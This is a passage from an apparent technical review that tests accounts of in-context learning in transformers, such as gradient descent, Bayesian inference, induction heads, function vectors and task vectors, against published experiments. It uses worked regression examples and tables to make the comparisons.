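Prompts that separate the candidate procedures are better evidence when they also resemble the training data, so the prompt on which the procedures differ most is not always the most useful. Suppose the testbed is regression with one coefficient, and the coefficient and the noise both have variance 1. Given the single example (10, 10), a gradient step of size 1/6 from zero produces a coefficient of 16.7, while the Bayesian posterior mean is 0.99. But if the training inputs also have variance 1, an input of 10 practically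 never appears in training, and the model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to either procedure.

### Prompts that leave the answer open

One way to get such prompts is to give fewer examples than the rule has coefficients. Suppose the rule has two coefficients and the prompt contains one example, with input (1, 2) and output 5. The coefficients (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit this example exactly. A learner's next prediction therefore depends on how it chooses among them.

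| Procedure | Coefficients | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, smallest coefficients that fit | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 0.83 | 0 |
| One gradient step of size 0.1 from zero | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copying the output of the nearest example | none | 5 | 5 |

The query (2, −1) is perpendicular to the example's input, so the example gives no information about that direction and the three regression methods predict 0. Copying predicts 5. On the query (1, 0), all four procedures make different predictions.

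Akyürek and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a 16-layer transformer, using noiseless linear regression problems with eight coefficients. The reference procedures included least squares, ridge regression, a single gradient step on all examples, one pass of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time, and two rules that average the outputs of the three nearest inputs. The researchers measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each procedure. They also fitted a linear rule to the transformer's predictions on many new inputs and compared its coefficients with those of each procedure, to guard against chance agreement on a few queries.

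The squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, and the nearest-neighbour rules fitted much worse. With fewer than eight examples, the transformer's predictions matched those from the smallest coefficients that fit. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this is because they drew the training coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes the smallest fitting coefficients the best guess. The experiment counts against nearest-neighbour copying and a single gradient step, but it cannot separate least squares from Bayesian inference, because the two make the same predictions when there is no noise. To separate them, Akyürek and colleagues used noisy prompts, on which the Bayesian penalty fitted best.

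Shallower transformers, with two to four layers, came closest to ridge regression on the noise-free prompts, although a ridge penalty makes predictions worse there.

### Tasks missing from the training data

A Bayesian learner's predictions depend on its prior, so changing the training tasks can make two learners that otherwise agree predict differently. Suppose a regression testbed's training data contain only two tasks, with coefficients 1 and 2. A Bayesian learner whose prior matches these tasks gives weight to only those two coefficients, whereas ridge regression can estimate any value.

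Suppose the squared inputs in a long prompt sum to 100 and the outputs happen to be exact. If the true coefficient is 1, the learner who knows the list estimates 1.00 and ridge regression with penalty 1 estimates 0.99. If the true coefficient is 1.4, a task absent from training, the outputs fit a coefficient of 1 better than a coefficient of 2, with odds of about 22,000 to 1. The learner who knows the list therefore still estimates 1.00, while ridge regression estimates 1.39.

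Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this disagreement in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They varied K, the number of distinct tasks in the training data, while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed. With K up to about 64, the transformer's error on training tasks closely matched that of the Bayesian learner who knows the list of training tasks, and the transformer could not solve new tasks. With high K, it could solve new tasks, and its predictions differed from that learner's. The change came at a K of about 2,900, above which the learning curves looked like those of a model that never saw the same task twice.

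Raventós and colleagues call the second regime non-Bayesian, meaning that the model does not make the best predictions for the tasks in its training data. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian under a different prior, one that covers all possible coefficients, so a defender of the Bayesian account can fairly reply that the model has generalised the prior. But this reply weakens the account, because if the prior can be whatever fits the outputs, almost any sensible predictor counts as Bayesian and the training data can no longer contradict the account.

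The test also shows that two testbeds with the same architecture and kind of task can use different procedures, depending on K. Nobody has the list of tasks in a pretrained language model's training data, so researchers cannot compute the predictions of the learner who knows that list.

### Progress from layer to layer

Some procedures reach the same final answer at different speeds. Gradient descent and Newton's method are the best-known pair in the regression testbed. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Solving the problem outright requires dividing by the curvature (or, with several coefficients, inverting a matrix). An iterative version does this using only multiplication and subtraction, which suits a network made of layers.

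For the examples (1, 1) and (1, 2) with a penalty of 1, the correct coefficient is 1.0. From a first estimate of 0.5, the two methods continue as follows.

| Estimate | Gradient descent, step size 1/6 | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| Fourth | 0.938 | 0.996 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares it. Gradient descent reaches 0.996 only at the eighth step, and each further Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it.

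To apply this to a transformer, a researcher reads off a prediction after every layer and compares the sequence with the successive estimates of each method. Fu and colleagues did this in 2023 and concluded that transformers trained on regression converge across layers at a rate similar to that of Newton's method rather than gradient descent. The shape of the error curve matters more than the number of layers, because one layer might perform several gradient steps. If every layer performs the same number of steps, the error still shrinks by a constant factor per layer.

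The comparison is clearest against plain gradient descent. To describe their deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues needed a modified version that also transforms the inputs at each step. This version improves faster, so ruling out plain gradient descent does not rule out gradient-descent methods in general.

### The order of the examples

Ordinary gradient descent adds up the contributions of all examples before it changes the weights, so their order cannot matter. An exact Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent draws also gives the same answer for every order. The answers of pretrained language models do depend on the order.

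Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) tested this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, then reordering the examples must change the outputs of both by the same amount. They gave LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, eight news items labelled with their topics, in ten different orders, and measured how much the next-token probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples, which changed its weights, and prompted it without examples. The few-shot outputs varied far more with order than the outputs after fine-tuning did. The results were similar for GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

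Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) reply to an earlier version of this argument in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They point out that the objection disappears if gradient descent processes the examples one at a time. In the one-coefficient testbed with a step size of 1/6, processing (1, 2) before (2, 3) gives 1.11, and the opposite order gives 1.17.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, and with a popular variant, Adam. Few-shot prompting was still much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning was. However, they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes over the eight examples and measured only every 20 passes. Repeated passes probably remove most of the effect of order, and a forward pass that imitates gradient descent would be more like a single pass over the examples. So the order test rules out gradient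 descent on all examples at once, but is weaker evidence against versions that take them in sequence.

### Comparing whole output distributions

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMa-7B's output when it was given examples in the prompt with its output when it was fine-tuned on them. On four classification datasets, they used one, two, four or eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the matrix that produces the values in one attention layer, where earlier theoretical work suggested an implicit learner might be located. They measured accuracy and how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods had in common.

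The few-shot and fine-tuned models shared fewer top tokens than two few-shot prompts with the same examples in different orders. The agreement between those two prompts shows how much to expect when the method is the same. Accuracy also differed. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave between 36% and 49% on the four datasets, and took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, roughly what few-shot prompting achieved with far fewer. With a single example, some variant of gradient descent had almost the same accuracy as few-shot prompting on every dataset, but the matching variant differed from dataset to dataset.

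Shen and colleagues report that models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of training passes also shared few top tokens with one another. Few-shot prompting would therefore be expected to have low overlap with a particular fine-tuning run even if in-context learning were gradient descent with other settings. They concede that they could not search all the subsets of weights that might act as the implicit learner, and that their target, an equivalence for every pretrained model and every task, may be too strong.

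They also argue from the weights. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMa's size, but LLaMa's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. I think this is the weakest of the three arguments, because a model could perform the same computation in rotated coordinates, and its matrices would then not contain many zeros.

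### A similarity score needs a baseline

Some researchers compare a model's internals instead of its outputs. Dai and colleagues (2023) compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning in pretrained models and reported that both change the activations in similar ways. They recorded the output of each attention layer at the last token without examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the examples. Subtracting the first output from each of the other two gives two vectors of change. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

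Deutch and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same 1.3-billion-parameter models and added untrained ones. One had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token on entry and exit) and normalisation layers. An untrained transformer cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the measure itself. They compared both attention outputs and changes in attention scores on text-classification datasets.

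| Measure and model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Attention outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores, trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
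| Attention scores, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the trained model beat both baselines on only one dataset. On attention scores, it was clearly ahead on SST5 and Subj and close to the best baseline on the others. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models do at least as well, which is right for the outputs but too strong for the scores.

A similarity score therefore only means something relative to what models without the mechanism would get.

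A baseline of large enough pure noise would also have exposed a flaw in the original measure. Dai and colleagues scaled each activation vector to length 1 before subtracting the vector without examples. Suppose the vector without examples is z, with length 1, and that prompting adds a random vector r and fine-tuning adds a random vector r′, both of length √3 and perpendicular to z and to each other. Both results then have length 2, so after scaling, the two changes are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Both changes contain −z/2, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, even though r and r′ are unrelated. Without the scaling, the similarity would be 0. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average score for ordinary fine-tuning across six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

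A baseline can also strengthen a claim. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to read the sum of the products xy from their transformer's activations. For comparison, they trained a second transformer on prompts that all used the same coefficients, so it did not need to learn anything from the examples. Probes recovered the sum much less well from this model, so the information in the first model does not simply come from the inputs or from a powerful probe.

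Deutch and colleagues do not reject every link between in-context learning and gradient descent. They distinguish fine-tuning the transformer itself, which Dai and colleagues had in mind, from von Oswald and colleagues' claim that a forward pass takes gradient steps on a much smaller function, such as a linear rule. Their results bear on the first. Deutch and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning was an unlikely candidate: a layer's output in a forward pass can depend only on the layers below it, but the change to a layer in fine-tuning depends on gradients from the layers above.

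Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that respects this limit by giving each layer its own prediction and loss. The average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. Both values are still low, and they caution that the new method changes the layers more strongly, which could raise the scores for unrelated reasons.

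### Testing Bayesian prediction with imagined data

One test for Bayesian inference doesn't require knowing the prior. A learner that fills in missing observations by sampling from its own predictions gains no information, so its forecast should stay the same on average. This martingale property must hold for any Bayesian learner that treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

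In the two-state Markov chain, B has followed A three times out of four. The learner predicts what will follow A next, samples an outcome from its own prediction, adds it to the data and predicts again. The last column is the average of the new predictions, weighted by the probability the learner gave each outcome.

| Learner | Probability of B now | After an imagined B | After an imagined A | Average |
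|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, flat prior | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Induction head that averages its copies | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One gradient step of fixed size 1/4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.94 |

The Bayesian learner and the induction head both pass the test. The fixed gradient step fails because an imagined B raises its prediction while an imagined A leaves it unchanged, so the average goes up. Failing is evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but a model that passes is not necessarily Bayesian.

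Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to six pretrained models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used three kinds of data: coin flips with a fixed bias, numbers from a normal distribution, and short sentences about whether a patient has a symptom and a disease. They gave each model some observations, had it generate more, and checked whether the average drifted over the generated sequence and whether later values were related to earlier ones in a consistent way. They compared the results with the 95% range for a Bayesian reference model sampled in the same way.

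With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Models left the range more often with 100 generated flips. With 100 observed and 50 generated normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models tested on the sentences about patients, also deviated there.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more coin flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian learner, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian learner. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

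Falck and colleagues' own discussion of acceptable deviations provides part of a defence of the Bayesian account. A language model does many things besides predicting coin flips, and at each step there may be a small chance that it slips into some other behaviour. If that chance were 1%, the probability of at least one slip would be 22% over 25 generated flips and 63% over 100. A model that was Bayesian apart from such slips would look worse on longer sequences, as in the coin experiment. Falck and colleagues therefore prefer short sequences and remove outliers. Because of these possible slips, the evidence from long runs of coin flips is weaker than the evidence from the normally distributed numbers.

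A defender of the Bayesian account can also question whether the model should be expected to treat the data as exchangeable. In the GINC testbed, Xie and colleagues' Bayesian learner assumes that the prompt is a document from a hidden Markov model, in which order matters. Such a learner can be perfectly Bayesian and still treat a list of coin flips as ordered text. However, the Bayesian account would then no longer imply that a model handles independent examples properly, and few-shot prompts usually contain independent examples. On balance, the results of Falck and colleagues make exact Bayesian inference over independent examples implausible for the models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, but an approximate or sequential version remains possible.

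### Copying against combining

In ordinary few-shot prompts, copying from a similar example and working out the rule often give the same answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which the two answers differ. In one prompt, "small" adds the ending -il to a made-up word, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows each ending separately and three of the four combinations, then asks for the fourth, "big many", on the new word "wug". Combining the definitions gives wug-or-nak. The closest example is a "big one" word ending in -or-um, so copying its endings gives wug-or-um. The words, endings and meanings change with every prompt, so a model cannot have memorised the answer.

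Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers in 17 pretrained models. The copying share is the probability of the copied form divided by the sum of both probabilities. Six models had a share of at least 0.70, eight had a share of at most 0.30, and three were in between. The table shows some of these models, with the proportion of prompts on which the correct form was the most probable of four candidates (25% by chance) and the proportion on which the model wrote the correct form unaided.

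| Model | Copying share | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Model size alone does not explain which models copy and which combine. Pythia with 12 billion parameters copies, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion combines. If someone checks a testbed's finding against only one language model, the result therefore depends on which model they choose, since a testbed that copies would match Pythia but not Qwen3.

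The test distinguishes a model that reuses a whole neighbouring example from one that combines the definitions. It does not separate induction heads from every other mechanism, because induction-like heads might also produce wug-or-nak by copying -or from the line that defines "big" and -nak from the line that defines "many". The test also does not distinguish a Bayesian learner from gradient descent.

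Yang and colleagues next looked for the part of the prompt that controls the answer. They blocked attention to chosen tokens from the position where the model produces its answer, while every other position could still attend to them. They then measured the change in the margin, which is the log probability of the correct form minus that of the copied form. In Pythia 2.8B the margin was −2.1, so the copied form was about eight times as probable. Blocking the conflicting ending in the closest example (-um) raised the margin to +2.6. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the word for the requested value ("many") lowered it from +8.9 to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines made little difference. In general, the closest ending had the larger effect in models that copy, and the requested value had the larger effect in models that combine.

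### When the switch happens in training

The developers of OLMo-2 7B published versions of the model saved during pretraining, so Yang and colleagues could follow the change. They found this order, by number of tokens read.

| Tokens read | What changed |
|---|---|
| 76 billion | Correct ending for the first feature alone |
| 224 billion | Writes combinations that the prompt shows |
| 336 to 630 billion | The requested value overtakes the closest ending as the main influence |
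| 338 billion | Correct ending for the second feature alone |
| 1.5 trillion (1.8 on new prompts) | Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance |
| 3.6 trillion | Starts to write the missing combination unaided |

Accuracy was no better than guessing until about 1.5 trillion training tokens, although the model had begun to use the prompt differently at least 800 billion tokens earlier. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore differ in what controls their answers.

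The pattern is fairly general, with exceptions. Yang and colleagues followed 17 training runs, of which seven ended above chance. In all seven, the requested value first became the stronger influence no later than the first saved version in which accuracy passed chance. None of the other ten runs made a lasting switch. But in one older OLMo run, the balance hovered around zero until after accuracy had begun to rise. When they replaced the made-up words with short codes, OLMo-2 7B made the switch at about the same time as its accuracy rose, so the long delay may be specific to word endings.

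The order also disappeared when they fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, using prompts that asked for the missing combination. Accuracy passed chance within 10 or 20 steps, and the switch in control came at step 20. Testbeds such as the regression one are also trained on the few-shot task itself, so they may learn the same behaviour as a pretrained model in a different way, and observations of how they learn need not carry over to pretrained models.

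### Changing the behaviour by training

Yang and colleagues then tested which kind of text makes a copying model combine by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, for one billion tokens. In one condition they replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations. Within 50 million tokens, the copying share fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and by the end the model wrote the correct form on 99% of prompts. Ordinary text left the share at about 0.84, as did real passages that define a term and later use it. Definitions in the training text were therefore not enough without examples of answering from them.

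Training documents did not need to ask for the missing combinations. In a smaller model, documents that asked only for combinations already shown on another word worked about as well. Discouraging copying was not enough. A training penalty on attention to the closest ending, applied to ten heads that favoured the copied answer, cut that attention from about 0.3 to below 0.01, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

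Yang and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning to train five models of seven to eight billion parameters on the synthetic documents. All five then wrote the correct form on at least 91% of prompts, but none met the researchers' criterion for improvement on other tasks that require combining rules.

Exercises that asked SmolLM2 1.7B to apply labels or terms defined in rewritten real documents had the opposite effect. After this training, accuracy rose by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three unseen classification datasets with made-up labels, but the copying share on the word-ending prompts did not change. Although both tasks require a model to follow definitions in the prompt, training that improved one did not improve the other. A testbed that matches a language model on made-up labels could therefore still differ from it on made-up endings.

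## Measuring induction heads and function vectors in both models

Prompts on which the accounts disagree can rule out a procedure, but they don't show which parts of a network carry out the remaining one. To find those parts, researchers score every attention head. The induction score measures where a head attends, and the function-vector score measures how much its output helps the model do the task. Researchers can compute both scores for a testbed and for a pretrained language model, although small testbeds need some adjustments.

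### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely to be predicted next (copying). They chose this definition because their earlier test, which examined a head's weights directly, is much harder to apply to large models with multilayer perceptrons.

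The induction score measures prefix matching, in four steps:

1. Draw N different tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and write the list twice, which gives 2N positions.
2. Run the model on this sequence and save every head's attention weights.
3. For each position i in the second copy, take the weight that the head puts on position i − N + 1, which is the token just after the first occurrence of the current token.
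4. Average these weights over the second copy and over many random sequences.

With four tokens, the sequence could be D K R M D K R M. From the second D (position 5), the head should attend to the first K (position 2), from the second K to the first R, and so on. If the four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the score is their average, 0.8. When N is 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014, so a score of 0.2 is far above that baseline. The tokens are random because, in natural text, grammar or meaning might lead a head to attend to the right position.

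Copying needs a separate check. The researcher multiplies the head's output by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each token, and sees whether the head raises the attended token's score more than the others.

The standard score fails in testbeds with few symbols. In a Markov chain with three symbols, the current symbol has usually occurred many times, and a head that averages over all its occurrences splits its attention among them. On a sequence of 50 symbols written twice, a head that does this averaging perfectly scores only about 0.04. Instead, the researcher can add up the weights on every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. The perfect head then scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.33. When the tokens in the repeated sequence are all different, this sum equals the standard score, so the researcher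 can use it for both models, as long as each has its own baseline.

### Induction heads in language models and in a Markov-chain testbed

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within a short period early in training. In the same period, the models acquire most of their in-context learning, meaning that they predict late tokens better than early ones, and the training loss shows a visible bump. This happened in language models of every size with more than one layer. Architecture changes that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when in-context learning improved. The same heads also seemed to take part in pattern completion more abstract than literal copying.

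A similar jump occurs in a testbed. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that each came from a different Markov chain. The models formed heads that predict the next symbol from the transitions seen so far, which is the copying with averaging described earlier. The models first predicted all symbols with equal probability, then used only how often each symbol had occurred, and then switched rapidly to using the transitions. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler, intermediate solution may delay the final one. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the heads come close to the best possible Bayesian prediction, but that the 2024 study assumed unlimited training data and did not explore how robust the model is to changes in the prior.

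The sudden change in both kinds of model is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because neural networks acquire other abilities abruptly too. Finding heads with the same attention pattern in both is better evidence, but it does not show that the language model uses them for few-shot tasks. In the prompt "sea: mer; bread: pain; house:", which ends in a colon, an induction head would attend to the tokens after the earlier colons and make "mer" and "pain" more likely. That favours French words but doesn't produce "maison", so another part of the model has to contribute the translation.

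### The function-vector score

The function-vector score is a head's result in the patching test by Todd and colleagues. To repeat the test, a researcher takes five steps:

1. Choose a task and collect few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. Todd and colleagues used 100.
2. Run the model on them, record each head's output at the last token, and average it over the prompts.
3. Take further prompts for the same task (25 in their settings), shuffle the outputs among the examples, and record the probability of the correct answer.
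4. Run each shuffled prompt again, but overwrite one head's output at the last token with its average from step 2. The head's score on this prompt is the new probability minus the old one.
5. Average over prompts and tasks, and repeat for every head.

If the correct answer has probability 0.12 on a shuffled prompt and 0.19 after the replacement, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Scoring all 448 heads in GPT-J takes 11,200 patched runs per task. A regression testbed outputs a number, so the natural equivalent of a gain in probability is a fall in squared error. Because the method changes one head at a time, heads that carry the same information as others can score too low.

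The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs. Its effect was about as large in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) as in GPT-J, and larger in Llama 2 (70 billion), where adding it raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%. The choice of heads matters. When Todd and colleagues added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer, accuracy without examples rose only to 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector.

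The vector also works outside the prompts it came from. Across 20 other prompt formats, it raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely. After the words "When I think of x, I usually", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the antonym 61% of the time with the antonym vector and never without it. Function vectors often encode which words are likely outputs, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone can't reproduce the vector's effect. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, as expected if later layers carry out the task.

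### How many heads to keep

Both scores rank all heads, so the researcher has to choose how many to keep, usually the top 2%. Todd and colleagues scaled the number of heads roughly with model size, so their numbers are mostly close to this. The 2% cut makes less sense for the small models in the last two rows of the table.

| Model | Heads | 2% of heads | Heads that Todd and colleagues kept |
|---|---|---|---|
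| GPT-J | 448 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 32 | 50 |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 102 | 100 |
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1 | not tested |
| Testbed with three layers of four heads | 12 | 0.2 | not tested |

The count for Pythia 70M comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, in which Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct but correlated.

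The cutoff has no theoretical basis. It selects some heads in any large model, even an untrained one, but in a testbed with 12 heads it selects none or, after rounding up, one. A comparison between a testbed and a language model should include the scores themselves, alongside scores from an untrained copy of each model. If the best head in the testbed has an induction score of 0.9 and the best head in the untrained copy has 0.05, the cutoff hardly matters. If the scores fall off gradually, results can depend on the cutoff, and the researcher should repeat the analysis with several.

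### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a similar representation by a simpler method that doesn't score heads. They gave a pretrained language model a few-shot prompt and took the whole residual stream at the last token, in an intermediate layer. Writing this vector over the corresponding one in a prompt without examples made the model do the task. They used a dummy query during extraction to keep information about a particular query out of the vector. This gives researchers a second test they can apply to any transformer. A task vector replaces the model's state at one position, whereas a function vector adds to it.

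Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for task vectors in transformers that they trained from scratch. (They are not the group behind the word-ending prompts.) Their main testbed was a three-layer model with four heads per layer, trained on regression with six coefficients. Each prompt began with a special token, followed by alternating inputs and outputs. They took the vector at an output token and wrote it over the special token in a prompt that contained only a query. With 50 prompts per task for extraction, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The error was somewhat lower when the prompt contained examples.

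Task vectors can arise in a testbed without any special training, but only under narrow conditions. They were clearest in the second of the three layers. In models with four or more layers, information about the task was spread over several layers, and the vector often did no better than guessing. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models can approximate the least-squares answer directly and have less need to store the task. This would also explain why a larger embedding (longer internal vectors) weakened the task vectors in regression. The researchers think such a shortcut is harder to learn in a task with discrete tokens, where a larger embedding strengthened the task vectors. In some regression models, the vector was clearest after about four examples and faded as the prompt grew longer. A vector taken from a single prompt did no better than guessing.

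Prompt format mattered as much as size. When the researchers put an arrow between each input and output, as Hendel and colleagues had done, none of four extraction methods found a task vector in the testbed. They think this is probably because a pretrained model has learned what an arrow means and gathers information about the task at that token, whereas for the testbed the arrow is just an extra token in a fixed place. A researcher who used arrow prompts in both models would therefore have missed the testbed's task vector.

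Two changes to training made the vectors stronger. The first was to limit each token's attention to the last three, five or seven tokens. This made the task vectors more stable but slightly reduced few-shot performance, and widening the window had the opposite effects. The second was to insert the vector from a chosen layer into a prompt with only a query and add the resulting error to the training loss. In eight-layer models, ordinary training gave almost useless task vectors. With the extra loss term, the vectors worked nearly as well as the examples, provided that the chosen layer was not among the first.

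The eight-layer models show that few-shot performance reveals little about a model's internals. Models trained with and without the extra term predicted about equally well from examples, but only those trained with it had a usable task vector. The two groups did differ on some new kinds of prompt. Those trained with the extra term adapted better when the task changed partway through a prompt of discrete tokens, but did worse when the regression coefficients were three times larger than in training.

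Yang, Lin and colleagues also used the extra term on GINC and RegBench. It improved the task vectors in both and raised few-shot accuracy, though only slightly in RegBench. They caution that in GINC the vector may carry some of the preceding text as well as the task. A testbed trained this way cannot show that task vectors arise naturally, because the researchers trained the model to have them.

### What a task vector can represent

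Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example that is a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. They studied transformers with linear attention on regression prompts with an arrow between each input and output. They proved that, for weights of a restricted form, the training loss has critical points at which each arrow token holds such a mixture. The weights of their trained models had the predicted pattern, and a task vector performed about as well as one example in the prompt.

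This conflicts with the result of Yang, Lin and colleagues, who found no task vectors in the arrow format in their testbed. Dong and colleagues used linear attention and position encodings, and let earlier tokens attend to later ones, whereas Yang, Lin and colleagues used standard softmax attention without position encodings. Dong and colleagues also found that the arrow tokens did not reduce their models' error. According to their theory, the mixtures become useful if tokens are dropped at random during training, because the mixtures preserve information about the lost examples.

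If a task vector is one example, with mixed input a and mixed output b, it can only represent very simple rules. A gradient step on this example gives the rule "multiply b by the dot product of a and the query", so every prediction is a multiple of b. A task that works in both directions, such as swapping lowercase and capital letters, has to turn x into y and y into x. The rule can't do this unless y equals x or −x, because both outputs must be multiples of b.

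Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-7B with ten examples. The table gives accuracy for tasks in one direction and for the same tasks with both directions mixed.

| Task | Examples, one direction | Task vector, one direction | Examples, both | Task vector, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters to capitals | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present tense to gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
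| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

For letters, the task vector usually produced the correct letter, but in the wrong case about half the time. It did much better on copying (0.98) and antonyms (0.73), the two cases where Dong and colleagues expect the rule to work because y is x or, loosely, −x. The French row is weak evidence because the examples barely helped with the mixed task.

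The task vector performs well on ordinary translation, which also needs many different output directions, so the argument is too strong as stated. Llama-7B must draw on word pairs that it learned in pretraining, which a regression testbed doesn't have. The failure on mixed tasks could also mean that a single vector can select one familiar task but not two opposite ones. The prediction held in the language model, but that doesn't establish that the model uses the testbed's mechanism.

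Dong and colleagues then inserted a different vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. In Llama-13B with four examples, average accuracy was 81.5% with the examples alone, 84.7% with one inserted vector and 85.6% with several.

### Choices that create or hide a match

Todd and colleagues evaluate function vectors a third of the way through the model, but the testbed vectors appeared in the second of three layers for linear regression, the third of six for a sinusoidal version, and late in the model for the discrete task. Testing at a fixed depth can therefore miss a vector. Searching all layers can overstate the result, since the best of 30 noisy results will look better than it should. To avoid this, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, chose the layer on 50 queries and measured accuracy on the rest. The same procedure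 works for a testbed.

**Token position.** Li and colleagues studied Google's open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using prompts that marked questions and answers with "Q:" and "A:". A task vector taken from the colon just before the answer restored accuracy on most of 14 simple tasks. Vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect on most tasks, even though a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of them. Identifying the task from a vector is therefore no evidence that the vector can trigger it, and a researcher who used only a classifier could find a match at almost any token.

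The right position to take the vector from can also change within an answer. When a task asked for an antonym and then the maker of a product, the vector from the colon triggered only the first part. In the 4B model, inserting it at the comma before a later part gave 0.4% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for a vector from the matching comma in a few-shot prompt.

The method worked poorly on two counting tasks, such as stating how many of three words are colours. The models improved with more examples, but even vectors from 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not capture.

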